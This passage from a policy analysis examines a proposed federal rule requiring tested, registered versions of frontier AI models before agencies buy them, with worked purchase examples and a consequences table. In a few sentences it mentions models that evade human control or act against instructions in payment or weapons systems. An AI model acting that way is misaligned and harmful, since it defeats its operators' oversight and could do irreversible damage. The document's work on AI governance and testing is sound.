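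The waiver lasts one year because an agency may need time to replace a model it depends on. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that the Defense Department tell Congress when it extends a waiver of its autonomous weapons policy beyond the expected period. Subsection (h) applies the same idea. Without the exception for testing, a federal laboratory could not use an unlisted model to find out whether it is safe.

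Finally, the ban starts on a fixed date. For section 1513, the only deadline Basumallik and colleagues list is a progress report to Congress in June 2026, so the Defense Department could take years to bind contractors. But if NIST were late setting up the register, no model could be on it, and a fixed date alone would force agencies to stop using all frontier models. Subsection (i) therefore lets agencies rely on an independent tester's published report until the register exists.

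### Two test purchases

Suppose an Interior Department field office wants a hosted chatbot for thirty staff. A reseller charges $25 per person per month, or $9,000 a year, which an employee will pay with a government charge card. This is a micro-purchase, so there will probably be no contract with the usual clauses. The employee finds the version of the chatbot's model on the register and places the order.

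Six months later the developer replaces the model. The office can keep using the chatbot if the register lists the new version. Otherwise it must stop, since an agency head is unlikely to seek a waiver for thirty subscriptions. The office might not notice the change, because the reseller hasn't promised to report it. But the developer has to notify NIST in advance, and NIST could post a warning on the register. The developer would also have a good reason to get the new version listed before the switch, since it would otherwise risk losing all its federal users on the same day.

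Suppose the Air Force signs a $150 million commercial contract for a system that schedules aircraft maintenance. That amount is plausible because the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to four AI developers in July 2025, according to Mintz (2025). The contractor licenses a widely sold model, installs it on the department's computers and trains it further on maintenance records.

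Subsection (a) would apply even if the model were a COTS item, as its maker might argue. The contractor's extra training is harder to deal with. It creates a new version of the model if it could materially alter the test results, and the contractor and the Air Force may disagree about whether it could. If there is a new version, NIST must find a tester with permission to see the maintenance records, which could take months. The Air Force could use a waiver in the meantime, but it would have to publish its reasons, and a sponsor might want to let it give them in classified form.

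The table shows what could go wrong with each purchase if Congress removed part of the provision.

| Element removed | $9,000 subscription | Air Force contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to section 1905 | The FAR Council could exempt it as a small purchase | Small subcontracts could escape |
| References to sections 1906 and 1907 | Officials could exempt it as a commercial purchase | The same exemption would apply to the department |
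| Reference to section 3452 | No effect | The department might be unable to pass the clause to the model's maker |
| Agency's duty | The employee could buy an unlisted model | The Air Force could buy one until officials issued a clause |
| Seller's clause | No effect | The Air Force would have no promise to enforce |
| NIST's power to add models | A capable model below the computing threshold would need no test | Same |
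| Rule on new versions | The developer could switch the office to an untested model | The contractor could retrain the model without a new test |
| Developer's framework | The developer need not explain how it handles dangers in its other models | Same |
| Updates to the standard | Testers would keep using outdated tests | Same |
| Independent tester | The register would repeat the developer's own claims | Same |
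| Rule on resellers and other products | The reseller could say that only the developer has duties | The contractor could say that it sells scheduling software, not a model |
| Waiver | Little effect, because the office can choose another chatbot | The Air Force might have to shut down a system it relies on |
| Fixed start date | The ban would wait for a rule | Same |

Agreements outside the FAR, such as the "other transactions" that the Defense Department uses for prototypes, would need their own wording.

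### Where the older laws are a poor guide

A camera either contains a Hikvision part or doesn't, but an AI safety test produces a score, which can depend on how hard the testers tried and what tools they gave the model. NIST would have to decide how much help with a cyber attack is too much, and a model just under the limit would be almost as dangerous as one just over it. The risk also depends on how an agency uses the model. The same model can do less damage drafting letters than controlling a payment system. Section 1533 accounts for this by having officials set the level of assessment according to each model's final use.

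Section 508 is a better comparison, because accessibility is also a matter of degree. But its marketplace rule, which lets agencies buy the best product available when nothing fully conforms, would be risky for AI safety. If every model on the market gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, the best of them would still be dangerous. A sponsor could use the marketplace rule for ordinary reliability and set fixed limits for the most serious dangers.

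The older bans also protected the agencies themselves. Kaspersky's software could have exposed the computers it ran on, and a model that evades human control could likewise harm the agency that uses it. But the people likely to misuse a model to make biological weapons are the developer's other customers, who could go on using it if the Interior Department cancelled its subscriptions. The condition reduces that danger only if developers change their models to keep federal business. Officials would therefore struggle to justify it with the finding they made for Kaspersky, that buying the product put the government at risk, which is another reason to write an express override.

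Models also change after purchase. A router made by Huawei will always have been made by Huawei, but a developer can alter a hosted model overnight, so a contractor's promise on the day of sale is weak evidence about the model an agency will be using a year later. GSA's clause requires the contractor to send notices of changes but allows seven days to do so, during which staff may be using a model with weaker guardrails. A register of versions can prevent this only if developers report changes in advance and someone checks that they do.

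Agencies could replace Kaspersky's antivirus fairly easily, but they have fewer frontier AI developers to choose from. In June 2026 the president ordered defence and intelligence officials to adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors" more quickly. If two of four suppliers failed a test, that policy would be hard to carry out, and officials would be under pressure to issue waivers or raise the limits. A supplier can also refuse the government's terms. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued publicly over contract terms in February 2026.

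### The case against safety conditions

The best argument against these conditions is that they would leave the government with worse AI than everyone else. Developers release new frontier models many times a year. If each test took three months, agencies might always be a version behind their adversaries, and the newer version might be safer as well as more capable. Defense Secretary Hegseth took this view in a January 2026 memorandum, writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

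Companies may also decide that federal sales are not worth the trouble. They already object to much milder terms. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticised GSA's June draft, in part because it might have excluded open-source AI. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) argues that AI systems may be unable to meet some of that draft's obligations. It adds that critics think the ban on training models with government data could make it harder to deploy the newest models.

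Opponents could also say that nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough. Testers can miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, and an official who sees a model on the register may stop asking questions. If Congress lets officials decide which models are safe enough to buy, a later administration could use that power against companies it dislikes.

It is reasonable to worry that officials would abuse a safety law for political ends, but they already have much of that power without one. GSA's June draft would have required models to be free of "ideological dogmas". According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause instead requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use. A statute that lists a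 few dangers and requires published results would give officials less discretion than this clause does, at least when they apply the safety standard.

The cost to sellers depends on how often they have to prove the same thing. Under the illustration, a developer pays for one set of tests per version, however many agencies buy it. For Section 889, by contrast, officials assumed that each contractor would make hundreds of representations a year. Testing could still be expensive, and the expense would burden a small developer more than a large one. Congress could pay for small developers' tests.

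Delay is the most serious problem, and the 30-day limit solves only part of it because it does not cover the tests. Developers could avoid most of the wait by giving testers access before release, though some may resist. Agencies could also keep using the previous listed version for a few weeks, and an agency with an urgent need could seek a waiver. If testing still took months, the case for a broad standard would be weak. The case for a short list of tests for severe dangers would be stronger, because buying a model a month late usually does an agency little harm, while a model that acts against instructions inside a payment or weapons system could do irreversible damage.
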